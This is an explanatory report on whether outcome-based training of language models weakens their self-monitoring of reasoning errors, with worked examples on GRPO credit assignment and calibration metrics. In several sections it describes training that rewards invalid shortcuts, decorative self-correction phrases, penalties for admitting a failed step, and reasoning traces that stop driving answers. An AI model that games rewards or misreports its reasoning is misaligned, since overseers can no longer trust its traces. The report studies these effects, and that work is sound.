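# Does training on text that looks correct make language models worse at noticing their own reasoning errors?

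## What it means for a model to know its reasoning has gone wrong

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This written reasoning is called the trace, or chain of thought, and a model trained heavily to write long traces is called a reasoning model. Self-monitoring is a model's tracking of whether its reasoning is still valid, as far as this shows in its words, confidence, corrections or internal states. The term does not imply awareness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, defines monitoring solely as how well an internal signal separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and compares this to how researchers study confidence in animals.

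One reason to doubt that models can monitor their own reasoning is the text they learn from. Published proofs and textbook solutions usually omit the mistakes made along the way. Models learn to imitate a great deal of such text, and are then rewarded for answers that are right or that people approve of. Neither kind of training directly rewards a model for noticing that a step has failed. Training might weaken this ability or merely fail to develop it. It might also develop it indirectly, since a model that catches its mistakes will get more answers right.

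### How training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model continues documents well but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

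The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same prediction task but narrows the text to examples of good responses, often worked solutions to problems. People write some of these solutions, but models write many more, which developers then filter. For example, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from a model, kept those with the correct final answer and fine-tuned on them. They only wanted to teach a step-by-step format, but a solution with an invalid step and a correct final answer passes their filter. This is how outcome-looking text enters training. Such text has the surface features of a correct result or derivation, whether or not the reasoning in it is valid.

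In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and the algorithm makes those with higher scores more likely in future. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction is used as the score. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

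Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked to add the primes below 20. It writes out the addition and puts 77 in a box. A routine extracts the boxed number, compares it with the reference answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check anything before the box. For code, the program is usually a set of tests the code must pass.

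*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this method to a base model without fine-tuning it first. It used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the average of a group of answers to the same problem. The reward depended only on the final answer and the required layout, not on the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces also grew longer and began to include checking and reflection, although nobody had trained the model on examples of these. This result is the main reason to take seriously the idea that rewarding answers builds some self-monitoring as a by-product.

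### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, for a problem x and a response y, as

R_out(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward instead adds up scores for the intermediate steps,

R_proc = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T,

where r_t is the score of step t given the problem and the trace so far. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a program can check answers, but they do not show which step caused a success or a failure. Process rewards do show it, at a price: Lightman and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

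A short derivation shows what the outcome reward leaves out. The problem is to find the largest real number x for which (x − 1)(x − 3) = x − 1.

1. Both sides contain the factor x − 1.
2. Dividing both sides by x − 1 gives x − 3 = 1.
3. Hence x = 4 is the only solution.
4. Check: (4 − 1)(4 − 3) = 3, and 4 − 1 = 3.
5. The answer is 4.

Line 2 is invalid because dividing by x − 1 requires that x not be 1, and x = 1 solves the original equation by making both sides zero. Line 3 is therefore false. The final answer is still right because the lost solution is the smaller one, so an outcome reward gives full credit. If the problem had asked for the sum of the solutions, the same division would have led to 4 instead of 5, and the reward would have been 0. The check in line 4 confirms that 4 works but cannot recover the lost solution. Someone skimming the text would see everything a good solution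 has, including a verification at the end.

This solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and people who label steps need a rule for deciding where it goes wrong. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Under that definition, an annotator could accept line 2, because the correct answer can still be reached from it, and mark the false statement in line 3. Under the stricter audit instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), any invalid or unsupported step is a flaw even when the answer is correct, which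 points to line 2. Two careful graders can therefore agree about the algebra but mark different lines as the error, so scores for finding errors depend on the rule used to label them.

Studies disagree about how often correct answers come with bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had people read correct-answer solutions to grade-school word problems and found at least one bad step in 3.4% to 19.8% of them, depending on how the model was trained. These estimates have wide margins because the raters often disagreed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes bad reasoning unlikely to reach the right one. When the models had to pick the better of two responses, they often picked correctly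 but justified the choice badly. This fits the explanation, since a guess between two options is right half the time. But a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the MATH-500 reasoning, so any flaw it missed was counted as valid reasoning. Lightman and colleagues, who worked with an older model on problems from the same MATH collection, thought bad reasoning with right answers was common enough there to explain why training labels from a final-answer check worked worse than labels from a step-by-step grader.

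### Measures of self-monitoring

The most direct test is to give a model a trace and ask it about errors. Error detection means saying that the trace contains an error, and error localisation means naming the first wrong step. For the derivation above, "there is a mistake here" is detection and "line 2 divides by something that may be zero" is localisation. A model that flags every trace detects every error, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on sound traces. It also matters whether the model wrote the trace itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models had more difficulty judging their own sampled answers than other true-or-false questions, because they tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

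Self-correction is going back in the middle of a trace and replacing a step. A model can use the language of self-correction without having found an error, even though such language looks like the clearest evidence of self-monitoring. The best-known example of self-correction is the "aha moment" in *DeepSeek-R1*. A model solving an equation with nested square roots squares it twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. The steps printed before the interruption are valid algebra, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The model may have hit a real difficulty in the lines that the paper leaves out, but the printed passage shows no mistake. Counting such phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how many errors a model finds.

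Abstention, or declining to answer, is useful only if a system mostly declines questions it would get wrong. The best system of Uesato and colleagues had an error rate of 12.7% when it answered everything and 2.7% when it could abstain on 30% of the questions. Skipping questions at random would have left the rate at 12.7%. Out of 100 questions, then, about 11 of the 13 wrong answers must have been among the 30 it skipped. The number of abstentions alone is less informative. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models on factual questions. DeepSeek's reasoning model left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its ordinary counterpart, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. In a smaller pair, with 14 billion parameters, the reasoning model also abstained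 far less, on 102 questions compared with 1,136, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the ordinary model's did.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure confidence by the number the model writes, by the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or, in the method of Kadavath and colleagues, by the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Written numbers tend to be coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that, on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 78% of them fall on three round values.

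The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the notation of *Rescaling confidence* (2026),

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. The best value is 0.

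Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can be very overconfident and still score 1.

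Take two models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 75 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 75 right answers | 75% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 25 wrong answers | 75% | 95% |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But all 100 answers have the same confidence, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Ties count as half, which makes the AUROC 0.5. Model B's answers all fall in the top confidence bin, from 90% to 100%. Its average confidence there is 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 95% = 98%, against an accuracy of 75%, which gives the ECE of 0.23. In all 1,875 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, however, the right one has the higher confidence. Anyone who learns from a few graded examples to distrust B's answers when their confidence is below 97%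 will catch all 25 errors. No such rule can separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

The figure of 0.23 depends on how the answers are binned. Ten equal-width bins are a common default, used in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), for example, but Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin, which would make B's ECE about 0.24. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, as the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and A does better on this measure too, with 0.19 against B's 0.23.

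Cacioli makes the same point with a similar invented pair, and measurements on real models support it. *System Switch* (2026) tested models on 600 command questions. Among those not trained for the task, the two best calibrated, both with an ECE of 0.10, ranked only in the middle for discrimination. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict discrimination either. Of the four small open models Cacioli tested on trivia questions, the most accurate (62.7% right) had the lowest AUROC, 0.760, and the least accurate (47.8%) had the highest, 0.847. Four models are too few for a general rule, and grading errors can distort the rankings. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. However, the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, and the exact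 reversal disappeared once Cacioli fixed the grader.

Terminology varies between papers. *System Switch* uses "metacognitive sensitivity" for what this report calls discrimination. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the two and reserves "metacognitive sensitivity" for measures that account for how well the model does the task.

A model can have a high AUROC without fully monitoring its own reasoning, for two reasons. First, its confidence may follow the difficulty of the question instead of the state of its reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues raise this about their own results, and *System Switch* tries to control for it by also comparing right and wrong answers within one category of question. Second, these scores nearly always judge confidence against the final answer, so a model that was highly confident in the derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3) would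 get credit because its answer, 4, is correct.

### Four meanings of "worse"

The claim that training makes models worse at noticing their errors could mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

Getting worse at noticing errors could mean that the ability itself declines, so that a model misses flaws after training that it would have caught before. It could also mean that checking improves more slowly than problem-solving, or stays the same while problem-solving improves. The model might still register an error internally but not report it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Or the model might check as well as before but face errors that are harder to spot, because training has removed the easy ones.

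These readings make different predictions about the same model before and after training.

| Reading of "worse" | Same faulty traces, before and after | The model's own remaining errors | Probe on the same faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability declines | Detection falls | Detection falls | Separation of valid from invalid steps gets weaker |
| The ability lags behind problem-solving | Detection holds or rises, by less than the solve rate | Could go either way | Separation holds or improves |
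| The signal stays inside | Reported detection falls | Reported detection falls | Separation holds |
| The remaining errors are harder to see | Detection holds | Detection falls | Separation holds |

Testing only the finished model cannot show whether its ability to notice errors declined or just failed to keep pace with its ability to solve problems, because a model that solves well but checks poorly fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires a measurement from before the training. If the model still registers its errors internally but doesn't report them, a different prompt or a little training that rewards reporting errors should quickly restore detection. A real decline should take longer to repair. These explanations can also be true together. A model might lose a little of the ability, fail to report some of the errors it still detects, and make subtler mistakes as well.

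A checker's detection rate can fall solely because the errors have changed, and this explanation is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a checker catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. Before training, the model's traces contain 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. The checker catches, on average, 45 of the obvious errors and 2 of the subtle ones, which is 47 out of 60, or 78%. Training then removes 45 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The same checker now catches, on average, 4.5 of the 5 remaining obvious errors and 2 of the 10 subtle ones, which is 6.5 out of 15, or 43%.

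The user may even be better off after training. If there were 1,000 traces with at most one error each, and the checker never raised a false alarm, then 13 of the 953 unflagged traces were faulty before training (1.4%), compared with 8.5 of 993.5 afterwards (0.9%). But when an error does occur, the checker now misses it more than half the time, up from about one time in five.

Selection of this kind also happens on purpose. When Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to send to their labellers, they picked wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because labels on those would be the most useful for training it. The reward model's detection rate on that sample would look poor because the sample was selected for errors it had missed. In the invented example, reporting the two kinds of error separately would have shown that the detection rates were 90% and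 20% both before and after. Real errors aren't labelled by kind, so the comparison has to use the same set of faulty traces at both points.

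## What the training objectives reward and leave unrewarded

Each training objective is a formula, so one can work out what it rewards before looking at any experiment. None of the common objectives contains a term for noticing a failed reasoning step, so they can reward this only indirectly.

### Predicting finished text

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the cross-entropy loss,

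L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1)),

where x is the prompt and y_i is the token that comes next in the training text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. In a finished solution, the text after a bad step is usually just the next step, because an author who had noticed the mistake would have deleted it. A model that gives much probability to "this step is wrong" at that point has a higher loss than one that carries on, even if the step is in fact wrong.

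Including wrong turns in the training text, as well as correct steps, helps models solve problems. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) reports that models trained on whole searches, including wrong turns, substantially outperformed models trained only on the optimal steps. In one setting of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which uses grade-school mathematics problems, pretraining on mistakes followed by their corrections raised accuracy from 78% to 95%. A model pretrained on error-free solutions reached only 80% when it could redo a step after an error was detected.

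But real pretraining text includes forum threads and marked homework in which people point out mistakes, as well as finished solutions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* started. Its answers already contained passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Next-token training may also build an internal signal of error that the model seldom puts into words, since detecting a failed step makes it easier to predict a wrong final answer or a reader's objection.

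The same loss can also make a base model well calibrated, although nobody asks it for confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If a is the share of right answers and c the probability the model gives them, the average loss, ignoring differences of wording, is

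−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = a. For a = 0.6, the loss is 0.696 at c = 0.7 and 0.673 at c = 0.6. The model could therefore lower its loss by a simple rule: wherever it is 70% confident, shift some probability away from its favourite answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this type would lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

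The rule is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausibly for a problem that takes twenty lines of working, so the theory does not predict calibration on such problems. It also does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise this loss. Measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues largely agree on both points. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but the same models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first.

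This calibration is therefore of limited use for self-monitoring, because it reflects what the model can predict from the question, not the state of its reasoning. If calibration declined after reinforcement learning, that would not prove that the model had become worse at checking its steps.

### How GRPO assigns credit

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of traces from the model and gives each trace a reward r_i. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, defines the advantage of trace i as

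A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. With an outcome reward, every token in the trace gets this same number. The update then makes the tokens of traces with a positive advantage more likely and those of traces with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight traces for one problem, four valid and four invalid. Valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, since a model can miscopy a result or give it in a form the checker rejects. Invalid traces reach it 30% of the time. In a typical group, all four valid traces and one invalid trace reach the right answer. The mean reward is then 5/8 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each trace with the right answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29. The invalid trace with the right answer gets the same +0.77 as the valid traces on every token,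 including those of its bad step.

The invalid traces still receive less reward on average, because most of them end in wrong answers. But if 85% of them reached the right answer instead of 30%, the reward advantage of valid traces would almost disappear.

| | Invalid traces right 30% of the time | Invalid traces right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.33 |
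| Advantage of any right answer | +0.82 | +0.38 |
| Advantage of any wrong answer | −1.22 | −2.65 |
| Average advantage, valid trace | +0.61 | +0.08 |
| Average advantage, invalid trace | −0.61 | −0.08 |

These figures are for a large group with the same half-and-half mix. In groups of eight, the average advantage of a valid trace is 0.63 in the first case and 0.065 in the second. Small groups also make the second case noisy. All eight answers are right in 34% of its groups, so every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from those groups. When exactly one answer is wrong, its trace receives the whole penalty, and that trace is valid 39% of the time.

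Fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers, as Lightman and colleagues did to teach a format, has the same weakness. It treats all solutions with correct answers alike and ignores the rest. About a quarter of the solutions it keeps would be invalid in the first case, and nearly half in the second.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a bad step lowers the advantage of its own tokens and earlier ones, but not later ones. This version did better than the outcome version on both benchmarks in the comparison. But it needs a model to score the steps, and that model must already be good at finding errors.

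### The case that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning

The average advantages in the example are positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones in both cases. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let p be the share of traces whose reasoning is correct, which they define as logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance of a right answer given correct reasoning, and β the chance given incorrect reasoning. As the group grows, the average advantages approach

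(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and

−p(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these give the ±0.61 in the table. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily raises the share of correct reasoning, even though the reward never looks at the reasoning.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. But even in a small group with mixed results, right answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one, so the kind of trace that is right more often still gets a higher advantage on average. Small groups do distort the size of these advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, when groups with uniform results are excluded, right answers get too little credit on hard problems and too much on sufficiently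 easy ones.

The assumption that α exceeds β is nearly true by definition, because accurate and complete reasoning almost always ends in the right answer. But it would fail if the model had memorised so many answers that invalid traces were right 95% of the time, while valid ones were right only 90% of the time because of slips at the end. The signs in the example would then swap. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pretraining can lead to right answers by coincidence, and that GRPO would then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

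A more common difficulty is that the theorem averages over all invalid traces. Suppose that, in the first case of the example, about 27% of the invalid traces use a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, and the rest are blunders that are right 10% of the time. Together they are right about 30% of the time, as before. The blunders have an average advantage of −1.02, but the shortcut's is +0.51, so training makes the shortcut more common at first. As the blunders disappear, shortcuts make up more of the remaining invalid traces, and the problem turns into the second case. Valid reasoning still has a higher advantage than the shortcut, but the gap is only a sixteenth of the gap between valid reasoning and blunders.

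Wen and colleagues expect the opposite, that β will fall during training and widen the gap. Their proof does not establish this, and their experiments give it mixed support. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by DAPO, a method closely related to GRPO. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled traces has the right answer. By that measure, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew, a pattern that other researchers had taken as a sign that RLVR adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues then counted a trace as a success only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. With this added requirement, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

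They also repeated the training and judged the reasoning traces as it progressed. Among traces with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered many of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, too, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning. This is what we would expect if outcome rewards favour valid reasoning but provide little further training signal once most answers are right.

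An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made all these judgements. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its judgements by hand, but reasoning with a flaw that it consistently missed would count as correct. Also, the experiments measure the validity of what a model writes, which could improve without the model becoming any better at recognising invalid steps.

### Text that accompanies reward

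The proof's only assumption about logic is that correct reasoning makes a right answer more likely, so it would also hold for any other property with the same link to right answers. Wen and colleagues apply the same formula to length. If long traces are right more often than short ones, the formula gives long traces a positive advantage, and Wen and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why traces grew in *DeepSeek-R1*.

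The formula gives no extra reward for an accurate warning. If a model writes an invalid step 4, adds "step 4 may fail", and then gives the same answer it would have given anyway, the checker still compares only the answer. In the first case of the example, every token of the warning gets −1.22 if the answer is wrong and +0.82 if it is right, the same values the trace would have got without the warning.

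The objective doesn't change how often the model gives an idle warning after a step has failed, which is the rate that matters for self-monitoring. Once a step has failed, traces with and without an idle warning have the same chance of reaching a right answer, so over enough samples the updates for and against the warning cancel out. Warnings should still become rarer overall as training proceeds, because failed steps become rarer. Traces with warnings have a below-average advantage because warnings tend to appear in traces that have gone wrong, and those traces are right less often.

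In practice, the cancellation is imperfect. The algorithm samples only a few whole traces per problem, and two traces rarely share the same first three steps, so it almost never compares traces that differ only in whether they include a warning at a given point. A single update reinforces whatever text accompanies the reward, useful or not, so the rate of warnings can rise or fall by chance. Useless text can also persist indefinitely, because nothing in the reward removes it. A model that has learned to produce an answer without using its written reasoning may keep writing the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 19 of 40 tasks, a model's answers depended less on its trace after RLVR than before.

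The training algorithm can also favour traces because of their length. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each trace's contribution by its length. If two wrong traces have the same advantage, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token of the longer trace gets half the penalty. This favours longer traces among the wrong ones and shorter traces among the right ones. Phrases such as "wait, let me check that" lengthen a failing trace, so they could become more common without the model finding more errors. Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They also found that DeepSeek's trained model used the language of self-reflection more than its base model did, but that such language was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

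An outcome reward does directly discourage one kind of honesty. A model that finds a failed step, cannot repair it, and says so instead of answering gets a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. If it had continued with the invalid reasoning, it would have been right 30% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. The average advantage in the first case is −0.61 for continuing and −1.22 for stopping. In the second, it is −0.08 for continuing and −2.65 for stopping, so the model is penalized more for admitting the error when invalid reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

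RLHF differs because the reward model scores the whole response, so a warning can change the reward even if the answer stays the same. The direction of the change depends on whether the people who compared responses preferred those that admitted doubt. If they mostly judged by how successful a response looked, a warning about a flaw they had not seen would lower the reward.

### Whether optimal training implies overconfidence

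Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole traces for their answers. For a problem x, the objective is the total probability the model gives to traces with the right answer:

J = Σ π(y | x), summed over the traces y that are correct.

Their Proposition 4.1 states that every optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct trace unless the objective includes a term that rewards variety.

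As stated, this is false. If a problem has three correct traces, a model has J = 1 whether it always writes the first, writes each a third of the time, or divides the probability among them in any other way. The proof uses a linear programming theorem that guarantees at least one optimum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one trace has all the probability, but does not exclude optima elsewhere. Ma and colleagues note in their appendix that any distribution over correct traces reaches the same value, and there they restrict the conclusion to optima at corners.

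Even a model that did settle on one correct trace would not be overconfident about that problem, because it would be certain and always right. One of Ma and colleagues' measures of confidence is the probability of the whole written response. By that measure, the model that divides its probability equally among three correct traces would be underconfident, with a confidence of one third and an accuracy of 100%.

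According to a second proposition, 4.2, training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Improving accuracy moves probability towards right traces, which tend to be more confident, so average confidence rises when it should fall. But the proof accounts only for the change in confidence, not for the rise in accuracy. Suppose that the stated confidence is 90% in right traces and 80% in wrong ones, and that the model is right 60% of the time. Its average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 70%, average confidence becomes 87%, which is only 17 points too high. As long as each trace keeps its stated confidence, moving probability from wrong traces to right ones cannot widen the gap on a given problem.

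Any harm must therefore come from how training proceeds or from how its effects carry over to other problems. Ma and colleagues briefly argue for the second possibility. A model's output probabilities vary continuously with its input, so extreme certainty on a training problem should extend to similar problems, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, the largest solution of (x − 1)(x − 3) = x − 1 is 4, but the sum of its solutions is 5. A model that is certain of its derivation for one question might be equally certain, and wrong, on the other. This is plausible, but continuity alone does not show how far the certainty extends, and a model can learn to respond differently to questions that differ by even one word. The extent has to be measured, and Ma and colleagues do report growing overconfidence on competition problems during GRPO training.

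The course of training can matter even when its endpoint is harmless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO and Dr. GRPO have the same endpoint, with every problem solved, but distribute their effort differently on the way. If a model solves a problem with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement on it a weight of

1 / √(p(1 − p)),

while Dr. GRPO gives every problem the same weight. GRPO's weight is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time. Much of the pressure thus falls on problems that are almost solved, or almost never solved. Chance can also narrow the range of traces a model writes, because a correct trace that happens to appear in a group gains probability and an equally good one that does not appear gains nothing. This stops once every trace in the group is right, since all the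 advantages are then 0.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show clearly in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the algorithm matters. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether disabling a particular gene will strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so training on it should produce calibrated predictions.

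Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with two other algorithms. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other samples. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, the models trained with PPO and RLOO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 or less, while the one trained with GRPO had an ECE of 0.239. The GRPO model had learned to predict 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and 99% whenever it was above. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the ECE fell to 0.002.

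Training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from real gene-editing experiments gave a similar result. The ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and between 0.036 and 0.040 with the alternatives. Accuracy was almost the same for all of them, at 67% or 68%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in calibration. Discrimination was also slightly worse with GRPO, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72.

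For example, suppose an experiment succeeds 80% of the time, and half of the model's predictions are 80% and half are 90%. When the experiment succeeds, the 90% prediction scores slightly better (−0.11 against −0.22). When it fails, the 90% prediction scores much worse (−2.30 against −1.61). The accurate prediction therefore scores better on average (−0.50 against −0.54). But GRPO compares predictions within a group, where all of them face the same outcome. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the better prediction +1 and the worse one −1 whether the experiment succeeds or fails, which removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong. Since successes are four times as common as failures, the 90% prediction gets an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the accurate one gets −0.6.

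This mechanism does not apply directly to mathematics. A mathematics problem has one fixed answer and the usual reward is 0 or 1, so dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each problem counts. It cannot give a less accurate kind of trace a higher average advantage than a more accurate kind. The growing overconfidence that Ma and colleagues report on competition problems therefore needs another explanation. The experiments do show that reinforcement learning on outcomes can produce well-calibrated confidence if the reward scores the confidence itself.

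### When noticing an error pays

Under an outcome reward, noticing a failed step helps a model only if what it does next improves the final answer, so a model that never manages a repair gains nothing, however reliably it notices errors. Suppose that in one of the invalid traces among the eight, the model notices the bad step and tries to repair it, and that such attempts correct half of the answers that would have been wrong and spoil none that would have been right. If invalid traces normally reach the right answer 30% of the time, the attempt raises this trace's rate to 65% and its average advantage by 0.71, from −0.61 to +0.10. If they normally do so 85% of the time, the attempt raises the rate only to 92.5% and the advantage by only 0.23.

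The incentive is therefore strongest for errors that change the answer and that the model can fix. It is absent for errors like the division by x − 1 when the problem asks for the largest solution, because the answer is 4 whether or not the model fixes the error. A model can also get fewer answers wrong, and earn the same reward, without finding the bad step. It can solve the problem again by another method, or substitute its answer into the original equation and start over if the two sides differ.

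Outcome rewards could thus train error detection, a general habit of rechecking, or a mixture, and the reward would look the same in each case. If they train detection, it might extend to errors that leave the answer unchanged, since an invalid division is the same mistake whether or not the solution it loses changes the answer. It might also stay confined to cases where something visibly goes wrong, such as a failed substitution. The formulas do not determine which happens, because that depends on what the network learns from the examples it sees.

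## Training experiments on confidence

Experiments that measure confidence before and after training give conflicting results. Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and good responses) and preference training often leave models overconfident. RLVR has made confidence less informative in some experiments and more informative in others.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, but they also ran a quick test on a model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Recomputing them with a single temperature of 2.5 for every set of questions largely fixed the miscalibration. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. With two options, a probability of 99% becomes 86% at a temperature of 2.5.

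In that two-option case, adjusting the temperature never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so it cannot add information about which answers are right. The adjustment's success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

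*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models still used phrases that express certainty more often than phrases that express doubt. The paper also points to a likely cause. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored answers with neither kind of phrase highest, at 4.03, while answers that expressed certainty scored 0.82 and answers that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

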